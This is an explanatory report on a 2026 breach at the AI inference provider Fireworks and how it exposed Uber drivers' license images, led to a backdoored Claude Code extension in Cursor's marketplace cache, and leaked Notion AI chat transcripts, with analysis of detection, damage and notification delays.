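Uber's filing in Iowa shows that the driver's license files were in Uber's own storage. This partly explains why an AI inference provider would have them, which Stan found unclear. *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that Uber had set up a cloud storage environment for the vendor's use and that Uber's own cloud security team oversaw it. The environment held images of licenses and text extracted from them.

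Reuters gives a slightly different description in a story carried by Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), which says the intruder used the credentials to get into Uber's account with the provider. Both descriptions can be true. The intruder may have entered Uber's Fireworks account first and found a way into the storage from there, using either a key that Uber had saved as a secret or a permission that Uber had granted to Fireworks' programs.

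Uber has not said which it was. After the warning, it deleted or changed the credentials connected to the provider, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Record. This suggests at least one lasting credential existed, though companies often replace every credential they can after a breach.

Neither company has said what work Fireworks was doing with the licenses. Uber referred TechCrunch's questions to Fireworks, which did not answer the specific ones. The files may have been used to train or test a model that reads licenses. Training requires many photographs, each paired with the correct name, address and number, and testing requires the same pairs to score the model's answers. But the text could also be the output of a model already reading licenses for Uber.

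### From the theft to the first notices

Fireworks told Uber about the stolen credentials on 9 October, the day it published its first bulletin. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks and started an investigation. On 13 October, the investigators found that the intruder had used the credentials to access Uber's data, including personal information. Uber began notifying people on 10 November.

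Fireworks had already begun to contain the break-in when the intruder read Uber's files. Fireworks may not yet have known which credentials the intruder had, or the intruder may already have copied a key that only Uber could cancel.

The two days before Uber cut the connection were more than enough time to copy the files. If there was one image per person and each was one megabyte, the whole collection would be about 150 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in 20 minutes.

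News reports call the data stolen, while Uber wrote that the intruder "accessed" it. The difference is usually small with cloud storage, because opening a file, such as a license image, transfers a copy to the reader. The intruder could have deleted the copies, but Uber would have no way to know.

### Why no alert fired

Uber told the Iowa authorities that its monitoring of the storage raised no alert. The intruder had used valid credentials and access paths that Uber had approved for the vendor.

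When a storage service receives a request, it checks that the credential is genuine and that its owner has permission to read the file. If both checks pass, the service sends the file. It can also log the time, the identity that made the request, the file, the network address and the result. On 7 October, such a log entry would have shown Fireworks' identity reading a licence image that Uber allowed Fireworks to read.

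Monitoring software compares these lines with a set of rules. Many of the rules are meant to detect signs that someone is trying to force a way in, such as a run of failed logins, refused requests for forbidden files, or an account that suddenly gives itself new permissions. Someone who has stolen a working key doesn't need to do any of these things.

Other rules compare an account's behavior with its own past. They are more likely to catch a stolen key, but how likely depends on where the thief is working from.

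| What the log shows | Ordinary training job | Thief with a copied key on another computer | Thief working inside Fireworks' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fireworks | Fireworks | Fireworks |
| Permission | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Network address | Fireworks' machines | Unfamiliar | Fireworks' machines |
| Software making the request | Fireworks' usual program | Perhaps a general file-copying tool | Perhaps the usual program |
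| Files | Those the job needs | Perhaps everything within reach | Perhaps everything within reach |
| Time | While a job is running | Any time | Any time |

An unfamiliar address is the easiest of these signs to check, but it produces false alarms because an inference provider rents machines from several companies and its addresses change as it adds more. A security team that gets an alert for every new machine will soon stop reading the alerts. Uber's mention of approved access paths also suggests that the intruder's requests may have come through Fireworks' own systems, in which case the address would have looked normal.

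The amount of data read is a poor signal here too. Any sensible rule would catch an office worker who opened 149,346 licenses in an afternoon, but a training job reads the whole dataset, sometimes several times, and then may read nothing for weeks. A thief copying everything once would look much like another training job.

The order of the requests might have looked odd. A training job usually goes straight to the files named in its settings. Someone who doesn't know the storage has to look around first, so the log would contain requests to list one folder after another, then reads of files that no job had touched for months.

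The clearest sign would have been a burst of reads while Uber had no job running at Fireworks. Uber's storage log records what Fireworks' identity read but not why, so Uber would have had to compare the log with a list of its jobs to spot this. It is not public whether Uber did so, or whether a job was running on 7 October.

Once Fireworks had told Uber which credentials to look for, investigators could list everything those credentials had opened and check whether each request belonged to a real job, instead of trying to spot an odd request among thousands of normal ones. If Uber had kept detailed logs, this may be why it needed only four days to establish what its monitoring had missed.

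In an earlier theft, in 2016, intruders used a stolen credential to get into data that Uber kept at Amazon. They took 607,000 names and driver's license numbers, along with millions of email addresses and phone numbers, according to Fortune (2018). Uber learned of the theft when the intruders emailed its security team and demanded money. A later judgment, published by the Kansas Attorney General, bound Uber for ten years to rules about credentials that give access to its drivers' data, including a restriction on leaving such credentials in readable form in code on outside platforms. The 2026 theft was smaller, but it also included pictures of the licenses.

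### How 7,870 became 149,346

The first reports gave far lower victim numbers. They drew on Uber's filings for Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island, where the counts add up to 7,870. Stan noted that Uber had also notified residents of California and Illinois without giving a count, so the total was likely to rise.

The gap comes from the way states publish these filings. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* lists sample copies of the letters companies send to victims, but not how many people received them. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Security Breach Notifications*, a company has to write to that office only if it notifies more than 500 Iowans. Anyone adding up state figures will therefore miss some states.

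In a Texas filing recorded on 13 November, Uber reported 4,296 people in the state and 149,346 nationwide. The national total doesn't conflict with the lower one, which covers only three states. Lazzaroni gives counts for six states, shown here with approximate rates based on each state's population.

| State | People affected | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,296 | 10 |
| South Carolina | 3,430 | 60 |
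| Iowa | 2,999 | 90 |
| Massachusetts | 2,567 | 40 |
| Rhode Island | 1,873 | 170 |
| Vermont | 1,071 | 170 |

These six states account for 16,236 people, about 11% of the national total. No breakdown by state has appeared for the other 133,110.

The figures vary much less than the states' populations. Texas has nearly 50 times as many residents as Vermont, but only four times as many victims. If the storage had held the license of everyone who signed up to drive over some period, the gap between Texas and Vermont should have been much larger. The national total, divided equally among the 50 states and Washington, D.C., comes to about 2,900 each, close to the average of the six.

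This pattern would make sense if Uber had collected a sample to train or test a model. Each state designs its own license, so a model that reads them needs plenty of examples from Vermont as well as from Texas. Other explanations are possible, such as Uber sending Fireworks only the licenses that its usual software failed to read. The pattern also would not hold if California had a very large count.

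Reports differ slightly on who the victims are. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, calls them Uber users, which could include passengers. Arghire (2026), in *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*, calls them drivers. Lazzaroni describes them as people who worked through Uber's platforms, and found no sign that the theft affected passengers, Uber Eats customers or anyone in Europe. The victims are probably drivers and couriers, because they have to show Uber a license to work.

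### What the thief can do with a license

The exposed data includes names, home addresses, dates of birth, license numbers and images of the licenses. Uber also mentioned other information from official identity documents in some of its filings. Not everyone affected necessarily had all of this data exposed. There is no report that the intruder got passwords, payment card numbers or Social Security numbers.

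Losing the images is worse than losing a list of names and numbers because many online services check a new customer's identity by asking for a photograph of a license, which a thief with the image can supply. Some services also ask for a live picture of the customer's face, which makes the fraud harder. A replacement license would still show the same date of birth and usually the same address.

Uber said the credentials did not give access to any of its other systems. This claim is fairly credible, because a company can look up what it has allowed a credential to do. It would be less credible if the storage had contained passwords or keys to other systems, but no report suggests that it did.

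Uber is offering victims free credit monitoring and help with fraud through Cyberscout, a company owned by the credit bureau TransUnion. Victims have 90 days from the date of their letter to enroll, so those with letters dated 10 November have until 8 February 2027. Credit monitoring alerts people after someone has applied for a loan or card in their name. CyberSec24 also advises drivers to freeze their credit at all three major bureaus, which can stop someone from opening a new account. Neither measure would catch a thief who used a license image somewhere that doesn't check credit, such as another delivery app.

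In its notice of 10 November, Uber said it had not identified any misuse of the data. This is weak evidence that there was none, because a thief would use the licences at banks, phone companies and other businesses, which have no reason to report the fraud to Uber. The victims may not connect it with Uber either. As of 15 November, no group had claimed the theft.

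## Cursor: from one storage key to a malicious extension

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can read, write and run programs. In August 2026 it announced that it had joined SpaceX. It used Fireworks to train and run AI models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). An attacker obtained a key that Cursor had given Fireworks and used it to copy old training data, which contained credentials for other systems. By 29 October, the attacker had used those systems to reach Cursor's marketplace for extensions, which are add-on programs for code editors, and planted a malicious extension there.

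Cursor described the attack in two notices. *Security notice*, dated 29 October, warned users about the extension, and *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, traced the attack back to Fireworks. Outside researchers have analyzed the extension, but almost everything known about how the attacker reached the marketplace comes from the second notice.

### The key Cursor gave Fireworks

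Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a storage bucket and gave Fireworks a key that could read it. Cursor says Fireworks exposed this key, and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. The key was probably static and long-lived, not a federation token, which would soon have expired.

Cursor does not say when the attacker copied the data or which of the two Fireworks intrusions exposed the key. Either could have exposed it. In the first, the intruder reached secrets that customers had stored at Fireworks, which could have included this key. Fireworks found that intrusion 23 days before the malicious extension appeared. The second intrusion took place five days before the extension appeared.

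The only clue is that the key still worked when Cursor noticed the attacker and deactivated it. Cursor does not date this discovery, but it wrote on 13 November that it had been investigating for two weeks, which points to the end of October. Uber had cut its connections with Fireworks after a warning on 9 October. If Fireworks had told Cursor that same day that an intruder held this key, Cursor would probably have deactivated it long before the end of the month.

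So the second intrusion may have exposed the key, or the first may have exposed it without Fireworks realizing it at the time. Cursor may also have received a warning and not acted on it. Proof that the key was exposed in the second intrusion would settle whether that intrusion exposed secrets.

### Why agent traces contain secrets

The bucket held a limited number of agent traces, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of model training, so Cursor was allowed to train on them. Cursor says a small number of the traces contained credentials it had not redacted.

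A trace can contain a password even if the programmer never types it. Suppose a programmer at Tidewater asks a coding agent why the email program can't reach its database. The agent opens the program's settings file, which contains the database's address and password. It then runs the program and gets an error message that repeats the full address, including the password. To test the connection, it writes a command with the password in it. The agent needs all of this to find the fault, and the trace records every step, so it ends up containing the password three times.

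A coding agent often has access to much more than one password. The security company Rapid7 described a flaw in Cursor's Cloud Agents, which run on remote machines rather than the programmer's computer. Someone who exploited it could have reached the session's files, environment variables and credentials, along with access tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub. Cursor fixed the flaw in March 2026, and the flaw appears to have played no part in this attack. The trace includes only what the agent reads or what its commands print, but printing the environment variables is a common way to find out why a program won't start.

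Removing secrets afterward is difficult. Redaction software usually looks for known patterns, so it is good at finding keys from companies that start every key with the same few letters. A database password made up by an engineer has no such pattern. The software could delete every long string that looks random, but code is full of harmless ones, such as the identifiers for saved versions of the code. Cursor hasn't said whether its software missed these credentials or never searched the traces for them.

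### Why read-only access did not contain the damage

The key Cursor issued to Fireworks allowed reading files in the bucket but not changing, deleting or adding them. If it had also allowed writing, the attacker could have tampered with the traces, and Cursor might later have trained a model on the altered data.

But a read-only limit applies only to the bucket. Each password the attacker found in a trace gave them whatever permissions its owner had at another service, possibly including the ability to change or delete things there. Once the attacker had copied the data, they no longer needed the Fireworks key, so canceling it could not undo the theft.

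Cursor says the attacker started with the credentials in the traces and reached some of the online business software that Cursor rents from other companies. Cursor doesn't explain why traces from its users contained credentials for its own tools. Most likely, some of the traces came from Cursor's own staff, who presumably use Cursor to build Cursor. A contractor or partner with access to those tools could also have left credentials in a trace.

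The traces were "mostly from 2025", so some of the credentials may have been at least nine months old when the attacker used them, and still worked. It's also possible that the credentials used came only from newer traces.

### From business software to the extension cache

The attacker found archived source code in Cursor's business software. Cursor did not use this code in its live product, and some of it contained business contact details. The attacker also reached customer support records and emails, customer usage figures, contact details, and summaries of some conversations with coding agents. The support records included credentials that users had sent to the support team.

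Two of these are natural places to look for more keys. Programmers sometimes leave a key in source code, and archiving the code does not disable the key. Customers asking for help may paste a settings file or an error message without noticing the password in it.

The attacker found another credential, which Cursor says let them place files in the cache behind its extension marketplace. Cursor says only that the credential came from the exposed data of an internal system. After the attack, Cursor began scanning all its code repositories for secrets and extended its scanning to other internal data. This suggests the credential was in one of those places, though a company might well do the same after any theft of this kind.

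This credential gave the attacker write access, so they could now change what thousands of programmers received. The Fireworks key they started with had only let them read one bucket.

Cursor is built on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, but Microsoft reserves its extension marketplace for its own products. Cursor users instead depend on Open VSX, a public registry of extensions, as Kaspersky's *How installing a fake extension from Open VSX led to cryptocurrency theft* explains. Cursor's marketplace takes extensions from Open VSX and caches copies so that it can deliver them quickly. If the cache already holds the version an editor requests, the editor gets that copy.

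The attacker placed altered copies directly in the cache and so did not need to publish anything on Open VSX. Anyone who checked the extension there would have found the genuine one.

This caused some confusion at first. On 30 October, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that the malicious version had appeared on Open VSX, but warned that it hadn't established where the copy it examined came from. Some early commentators said that someone had hacked Anthropic, which makes the genuine extension. Heaton's *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied this.

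Cursor has since said that Open VSX never had the malicious copies and that the attack did not exploit any flaw in Anthropic's product. This is credible, especially because it implies that the tampering happened in Cursor's own systems. Microsoft's findings also support it. According to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, Microsoft said the malicious copies had never been in its marketplace or on npm, a registry from which programmers can also install Claude Code. Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been compromised.

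### The altered Claude Code extension

The extension lets programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their editor. Cursor's notice at first named only version 2.1.313 as malicious. On 30 October, Cursor added version 2.1.312 and specified that the altered copies were for Windows and macOS, according to the Japanese edition of the revised notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*.

The malicious copies were available for just over 11 hours on 29 October, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. In Britain this was 9:27 a.m. to 8:35 p.m., which covers a full working day. Heaton points out that programmers did not have to do anything to receive one, because their editors update extensions in the background.

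The malicious code would have been hard for a user to spot. Cursor's users received it under the genuine extension's name and identifier, in an update to an extension they already trusted. The attacker had added a short piece of code at the start of the extension's main file and left the rest alone, so Claude Code went on working as usual. In the theft that Kaspersky investigated, by contrast, a blockchain developer lost about $500,000 after installing a fake extension that imitated a tool for writing cryptocurrency programs. A careful user can sometimes catch a fake by checking its publisher.

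The security company Phorion discovered the tampering. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened Claude Code. The code had the user's permissions, so it could access their files and source code.

The code first collected information about the computer and its user, such as the username, the email address used for saving code, and the names of environment variables. It then tried to set up a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to log in later, using SSH, a standard system for controlling a computer remotely. Finally, it installed a small background program that tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute and kept running even if the user removed the extension.

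OpenSourceMalware found that the code picked out environment variables whose names suggested passwords, keys or cloud accounts. It sent only the names, so the attacker didn't immediately get the secrets. But the names show which computers hold keys to which services, and an attacker could use them to decide where to log in first. This is some evidence that the attacker was still looking for more keys.

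#### How many people received it

Cursor first wrote that at most 5,000 users "were affected". In its more careful November notice, it wrote that at most 5,000 users requested the versions in question on 29 October and may have received a malicious copy. Le Monde Informatique also stresses that the figure counts possible deliveries, not confirmed infections.

The limit stayed at 5,000 after Cursor added a second malicious version to its warning. Either the first figure already covered both versions, or it was a round number high enough to include the second. Cursor has not published a count of computers that ran the code.

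### How often the backdoor failed

According to Cursor's notice, errors in the malicious code made the backdoor fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" where the user had started Cursor with administrator rights. Hall's analysis supports the claim that errors made the backdoor fail, but shows that it could also work in other circumstances.

For the attack to work, the computer had to accept the attacker's login key, have remote login switched on, and connect to the attacker's server so that the attacker could reach it from outside. Macs come with remote login switched off, and switching it on requires administrator rights.

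Hall found that the code checked this setting incorrectly on a Mac. An ordinary user isn't allowed to see the setting, so the Mac returned an error message. The code treated the message as if remote login was already on and never tried to enable it. On Windows, a different fault would probably have stopped the code from setting up remote login.

But some people had already switched on remote login. On their Macs, the mistake made no difference, and the attacker could log in without administrator rights. For a user without administrator rights, the outcome on each kind of Mac would have been as follows.

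| What the code tried to do | Remote login off | Remote login already on |
|---|---|---|
| Send details of the computer to the attacker | Worked | Worked |
| Add the attacker's login key | Worked | Worked |
| Switch on remote login | Failed | Not needed |
| Connect to the attacker's server | Worked | Worked |
| Let the attacker log in | Failed | Worked |

Programmers are more likely than most people to have remote login turned on, since many use it to work on one computer from another. Nobody has published how many of the affected users had it on. If one in 50 did, and all 5,000 possible deliveries went to Macs, the attacker could have logged in to 100 computers. The real number could easily be much lower, because some users were on Windows and others may never have loaded the malicious version.

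Cursor worked with the cloud provider that hosted the attacker's server to shut it down, after which the background programs had nothing to connect to. Cursor has not reported that the attacker logged in to any user's computer, nor has it said whether anyone could tell from the server's records if that had happened.

Cursor was right that the backdoor would have failed on most computers. But according to its notice, even where nobody could log in, the code had added the attacker's key, installed the background program and sent off details of the computer. If a user left the key in place and turned on remote login months later, anyone who held the matching key and could reach that computer over a network could get in. Cursor therefore told affected users to clean up their machines in any case and to replace every credential the machine could reach.

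A working attack of this kind can do a lot of harm. According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026), attackers used a malicious version of another VS Code extension, Nx Console, to copy GitHub's private code in May 2026, and someone reportedly offered the code for sale on a criminal forum.

### What Cursor says the attacker did and did not reach

Cursor reports that the attacker obtained traces from fewer than 0.05% of users, all of them outside Privacy Mode, and API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. It does not give the total number of users or customers. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because one customer may be a company with thousands of users. Cursor also does not say whether the 0.05% is a share of all its users or only of those outside Privacy Mode.

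Neither percentage includes the people whose support emails, contact details or conversation summaries the attacker saw in Cursor's business software, and Cursor gives no figure for them. It says it has contacted everyone affected, so a user who heard nothing was probably not affected.

Cursor also lists what the attacker did not reach:

- prompts and code from users in Privacy Mode
- requests that users were sending to AI models at the time
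- customers' code repositories
- other extensions in the marketplace
- the Cursor app, its official updates and the production systems that run it

The claim about official updates is among the most important, because a malicious update to the editor could have reached far more than 5,000 people. To support it, Cursor says that it keeps the code for its releases in a separate hosting system that the attacker never entered, and that the attacker did not get the keys it uses to sign releases. A signature lets a computer check that an update comes from Cursor and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker with only the archived code could not have produced a valid signature.

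Even if the attacker never opened a customer's code repository, the stolen data probably included some customers' code, because agent traces contain pieces of the code an agent worked on. Cursor also says its production systems were untouched, by which it appears to mean the systems that run the editor and its AI features. Many engineers would also call the extension cache a production system, since it was delivering software to users at the time.

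### How Cursor responded

Cursor deactivated the key it had given Fireworks, ended Fireworks' access to all shared datasets and moved all its inference to other systems. It did this as a precaution, since it had no evidence that the attacker had seen live requests. As a result, Fireworks lost the inference work of a customer it had once relied on heavily.

Cursor then replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had seen, starting with the most dangerous, and afterward replaced every other credential in use across its internal systems. Replacing only the credentials known to be stolen would probably have missed some, because the attacker had twice found a working credential where Cursor apparently didn't know there was one. Cursor also asked outside services to cancel the customer keys they had issued, and sent team administrators a list of the keys to replace.

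It is unclear whether this work had begun before the malicious extension appeared. Cursor's account lists the publication of the extension as the step after the company detected the attacker and started replacing credentials. If the steps are chronological, the attacker used a credential that Cursor hadn't yet canceled. But if Cursor's investigation began only at the end of October, as "two weeks" suggests, the extension may have alerted the company to the attack.

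Cursor took its whole extension marketplace offline, checked that the other extensions were genuine, and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It also reinstalled its production systems and temporarily switched off internal services and some product features, which it said was more than the evidence required. Outside forensic experts helped with the investigation.

On 1 November, three days after removing the extension, Cursor blocked the last attacker activity it saw. The attacker was evidently still trying to get in, perhaps with another credential from the stolen data. Cursor believes it has contained the attack, which is plausible now that it has replaced all its internal credentials, but it can't take back the traces, emails and archived code that the attacker copied.

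Although the attack began with a key that Fireworks exposed, Cursor accepted part of the responsibility. It wrote that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate", and apologized to those affected. Fireworks' breach gave the attacker the contents of one bucket. The attacker got further only because Cursor had left working credentials in the traces and then in its own internal data.

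## Notion: chat transcripts held by a supplier

Notion sells an online workspace where teams keep documents and databases, with a built-in assistant called Notion AI. In November 2026, it told the owners of fewer than 1% of its workspaces that the Fireworks intruders might have obtained members' conversations with the assistant. Notion says nobody broke into its own systems, and that the transcripts were held by Fireworks, which had promised not to keep them.

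### Why Fireworks had the transcripts

The transcripts came from Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. Notion stored conversations for this feature and sent them to Fireworks for what Notion calls "classification jobs", in which a model assigns each conversation to a category. Tidewater's administrator might learn, for example, that 40% of the staff's conversations were about drafting emails.

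The model can return a single word for each conversation, but it has to read the conversation first. The prompt Notion sent to Fireworks therefore contained both the user's words and the assistant's answers. Fireworks could receive a conversation even if another company's model had written the answers.

Fireworks also ran open-weight models inside Notion's product. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *Notion AIのチャット記録、委託先Fireworks AIへの不正アクセスで流出 認証情報の変更求める* (2026) that Notion used Fireworks for training experiments with data from customers in its Learning and Early Access Program. Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) lists this training data among the affected data, but Notion's advisory of 12 November mentions only the transcripts and test data.

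### What became of the promise not to retain data

Notion promises large corporate customers that the outside companies supplying its AI models will not retain customer data. The promise excludes features that need stored conversations, such as chat history and Insights. A customer could easily have missed this exception, because the promise covered a conversation when the assistant answered it but not when Insights analyzed it later.

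Fireworks had itself promised zero data retention in its contract with Notion. But Notion found during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used", according to Notion's Help Center, as quoted by Cornelißen. An endpoint is an address that a program sends requests to.

Neither company has explained why the data was still there. Notion may have used the Batch API or the Responses API, the two services that zero data retention does not cover. The Batch API would suit work like Insights, where nobody is waiting for an answer. Fireworks suspended customers' own dataset transfers for batch inference, which is weak evidence that Notion used the Batch API. Alternatively, Fireworks may have mistakenly kept data at an endpoint that should have discarded it.

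Fireworks said on 9 November that it had found no impact on services that keep no data by default, including inference. That statement would be literally true if Notion's transcripts were in batch files, which Fireworks could count as datasets. But if an ordinary inference endpoint had kept them, the statement would be wrong, and other companies' prompts might have been stored in the same way.

### From test data to customers' conversations

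Fireworks' first warning to Notion, on the evening of 2 November, concerned only synthetic test data. Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and it deleted all its data there on 4 November. The warning about customer data came on 6 November, and Notion found the Insights transcripts in the copy of the final dataset that Fireworks gave it on 8 November.

Notion had deleted its data four days before it received this copy, so Fireworks must have had another copy that the deletion did not remove. Investigators may have preserved it as evidence or recovered it from a place the intruders had used.

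Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November and had published its advisory by the next day. It has revised the advisory at least twice. The 10 November version, according to Cornelißen, gave 3 November as the date of the deletion, and Notion corrected this on 12 November. A revision on 13 November added that Notion had found API keys in the transcripts. Notion had disabled its own keys on 11 November and, the next day, reported other companies' keys to their issuers.

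A further update from Fireworks on 17 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes, described two intrusions that had lasted much longer than the November notice suggested. The first ran from 3 August to 7 October and involved a flaw in one of Fireworks' services as well as stolen credentials. The second ran from 23 to 30 October and reached some production systems, not just development machines. In the second, the intruders obtained account and billing information for every account created before 30 October, and some customers' datasets, models and secrets.

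Both intrusions exposed datasets, so either could have exposed Notion's. The second is somewhat more likely because Fireworks first contacted Notion three days after that intrusion ended. The update also confirms that the second intrusion exposed secrets, so it is a plausible source of the key that Cursor lost.

### What the transcripts contained

Notion's description of the data, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, separates the conversation itself from the material around it.

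| Part of the conversation | Was it in the transcripts? |
|---|---|
| What the user typed | Yes, in full |
| The assistant's answers | Yes, in full, including anything quoted from Notion pages |
| Text the user had selected on an open page | Possibly |
| The rest of that page | No |
| Attached spreadsheets and images | No |
| Results of the assistant's searches and page reads | Not for most affected workspaces |
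| Meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries | Only if the user pasted them in or an answer quoted them |
| The user's name, email address and workspace | Not as labels for most affected workspaces, but possibly in the text |

Leaving search results out of the transcripts gives only limited protection, because the assistant's answers can repeat what it found. If someone at Tidewater asks what a certain hotel pays, the assistant might search the company's pages, find the contract and answer with the price. The transcript would then include the price, which is probably the part of the contract a competitor would want.

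Notion has not said how many people or conversations the breach affected. The share of workspaces affected is a poor substitute, because a workspace can belong to one student or to a company with thousands of employees. If a service had 900,000 single-person workspaces and 100,000 team workspaces of 30 people each, a breach of 9,000 team workspaces would affect 0.9% of workspaces but about 7% of users. Notion's real numbers may be quite different, but the affected workspaces are probably larger than average, because a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI is of little use to someone working alone.

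### What "unattributable" means

Notion calls the transcripts from the "vast majority" of affected workspaces unattributable, meaning they had no label showing their author or workspace and did not include the results of tool calls, such as searches. Notion adds that nothing beyond the transcript itself connects it to a person or company.

In its Help Center notice of 10 November, Notion had applied the word to all the exposed conversations, without the exception. In *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, Arghire (2026) says that most transcripts were unattributable. This differs slightly from what Notion wrote, because Notion counted workspaces, and a few large ones could account for a large share of the transcripts.

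How much protection the missing labels give depends on what people typed. Suppose Tidewater's head of customer support asks Notion AI to improve an email, and writes:

> Make this less defensive. It's for the Harbour House in Whitby, because our email assistant gave 40 of their guests the wrong arrival date. Say that I only took over support in March. Lewis will handle the refund, as I'm having knee surgery on the 14th.

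The assistant writes a new draft and quotes a line from a page about the hotel's contract, which says the hotel pays £900 a month and may leave after two serious errors.

The transcript no longer has Notion's label with her name and workspace, and she never typed her own name or Tidewater's. But if Tidewater's website lists the Harbour House as a customer, a thief can identify Tidewater with one search. A second search, on a professional networking site, might show who became its head of support in March. The thief would then know who wrote the message, when she will be in hospital and how close Tidewater is to losing a customer.

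The thief could also use the transcript for fraud. On the 14th, Lewis might receive an email that appears to come from the hotel, mentions the 40 guests and asks him to send the refund to a new bank account. He might believe it because the details are all correct and the person who knows the case best is away.

Deleting names would help, but software that looks for names would probably miss "took over support in March". Someone who knew the hotel trade might still work out the company from its product and its mistake. Almost any detail can identify a person when combined with others, so there is no fixed list of words to remove.

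Many conversations would identify nobody, since a request to fix a spreadsheet formula or find a synonym could come from anyone. The missing labels also make it harder for a thief to collect everything written by one person or company. This matters because details that are harmless in separate conversations can reveal much more when combined.

A thief looking for a particular company can search the transcripts for its name and have a language model go through the rest for names and valuable details. Running the model would normally cost money, but Fireworks linked the attackers to a group that sells stolen access to such models.

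The API keys Notion found in the transcripts could have been useful even to a thief who didn't know whose they were, because a key's first few letters often show which service will accept it. Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*, also draws attention to the exposed keys from other companies.

Notion could connect the transcripts to their authors, and it gave workspace owners a list of affected members with the number of affected entries for each. It probably did this by comparing the text with the original conversations in its own systems, since it says the stolen copies had no other link to their authors. "Unattributable" therefore means only that the labels on the stolen data did not identify the authors. Anyone who could also see the original conversations, such as an employee of Notion or the customer, might be able to match the two.

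### What Notion switched off and what it advised

Notion turned off Insights while it investigates and stopped using Fireworks to run open-weight models. It also plans to audit whether its most important suppliers keep their promises about retention.

Notion wrote to the owners of affected workspaces, who could download a list of affected members from a "Security incident review" page. Owners whose company had verified its email domain with Notion could also download the conversations, including a version that marked passages likely to contain passwords or other sensitive material. Other owners could send their members a link that showed each person only their own data.

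This also created a privacy problem, because at a company with a verified domain, the owner could read what employees had typed to the assistant. Employees may have thought that nobody at work would see it. Tidewater's head of support might not mind her employer knowing about her surgery, but another employee might have asked for help with a complaint about a manager. Where the domain wasn't verified, employees had more privacy, but they depended on the owner to pass on the link. According to Hacker News comments that Cornelißen cites, Notion did not notify individual members automatically.

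Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed. It told them to replace any passwords, keys or tokens in it immediately, starting with those that give administrator rights or access to live systems, and then to check those systems' logs for misuse. It also told them to watch for fraudulent messages that mention the incident or ask for credentials.

In its 12 November advisory, Notion told customers to replace credentials they had pasted into the assistant "during the timeframe of the incident". Taken literally, this advice is too narrow, because intruders who copied stored conversations in October could also have obtained passwords typed months earlier. The advisory gave no dates for the conversations. Affected customers would do better to replace every credential in the files they can download, regardless of when it was pasted.

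## How soon those affected were told, and what the law requires

Notion's customers learned on 9 November, 16 days after the second intrusion, that intruders might have their conversations. Uber began notifying its drivers on 10 November, 34 days after the intruder read their licenses on 7 October.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks finds the first intrusion, 6 October | Its revised public account, 9 November | 34 |
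| Second intrusion, 24 October | November notice, 9 November | 16 |
| Second intrusion, 24 October | First warning to Notion, 2 November | 9 |
| Intruder reads Uber's files, 7 October | Fireworks warns Uber, 9 October | 2 |
| Uber finds that the files held personal information, 13 October | Its first state filings, 10 November | 28 |
| Malicious extension, 29 October | Cursor names Fireworks, 13 November | 15 |

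Greig gives Fireworks' dates for the two intrusions and the November notice. David uses Uber's Iowa filing for the date its data was accessed, and Claims Journal uses Uber's California notice for Uber's later dates. The other dates come from Notion and Cursor themselves.

The nine-day figure for Notion is based on the assumption that the second intrusion exposed its data. If the first one did, Notion was told 27 days after Fireworks found that intrusion.

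In its update of 17 November, summarized by 日本時事新聞, Fireworks dated the first intrusion to 3 August, so the intruder had been inside for 64 days before the company noticed.

### Where the time went

The first notices to Uber's drivers went out 34 days after the theft. Fireworks accounted for two of those days, and Uber's investigators took another four to establish that the intruder had reached personal information. Uber has not explained the 28 days between that finding and the notices, but a company in its position has to work out whose licenses were in the files, find current addresses and arrange credit monitoring.

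Most of the delay in telling Notion's customers came before Notion knew of the problem. If the second intrusion was the cause, 13 days passed before Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved. Notion contacted its customers three days later, one day after Fireworks confirmed which data the intruders had reached.

Cursor warned its users quickly. It dated its first notice 29 October, the day of the attack, although its later account gives the publication date as 30 October. Those users needed instructions for cleaning their computers more than the supplier's name, which would have been more useful to Fireworks' other customers because they could have checked their own keys.

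Cursor probably suspected Fireworks well before 13 November, because soon after noticing the attacker it had deactivated the key it gave Fireworks. Cursor had a reason to be careful, since some early commentators had wrongly blamed Anthropic for the malicious extension. Fireworks made the connection public first. By 10 November its spokesperson had named Cursor and Notion among the customers it was helping, according to Claims Journal.

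### The supplier's duty and the customer's duty

Breach laws generally require a supplier that holds another company's data to tell that company about a breach. The company must then tell the people affected and, in many cases, a public authority. Those people usually have no relationship with the supplier, which may not know how to reach them.

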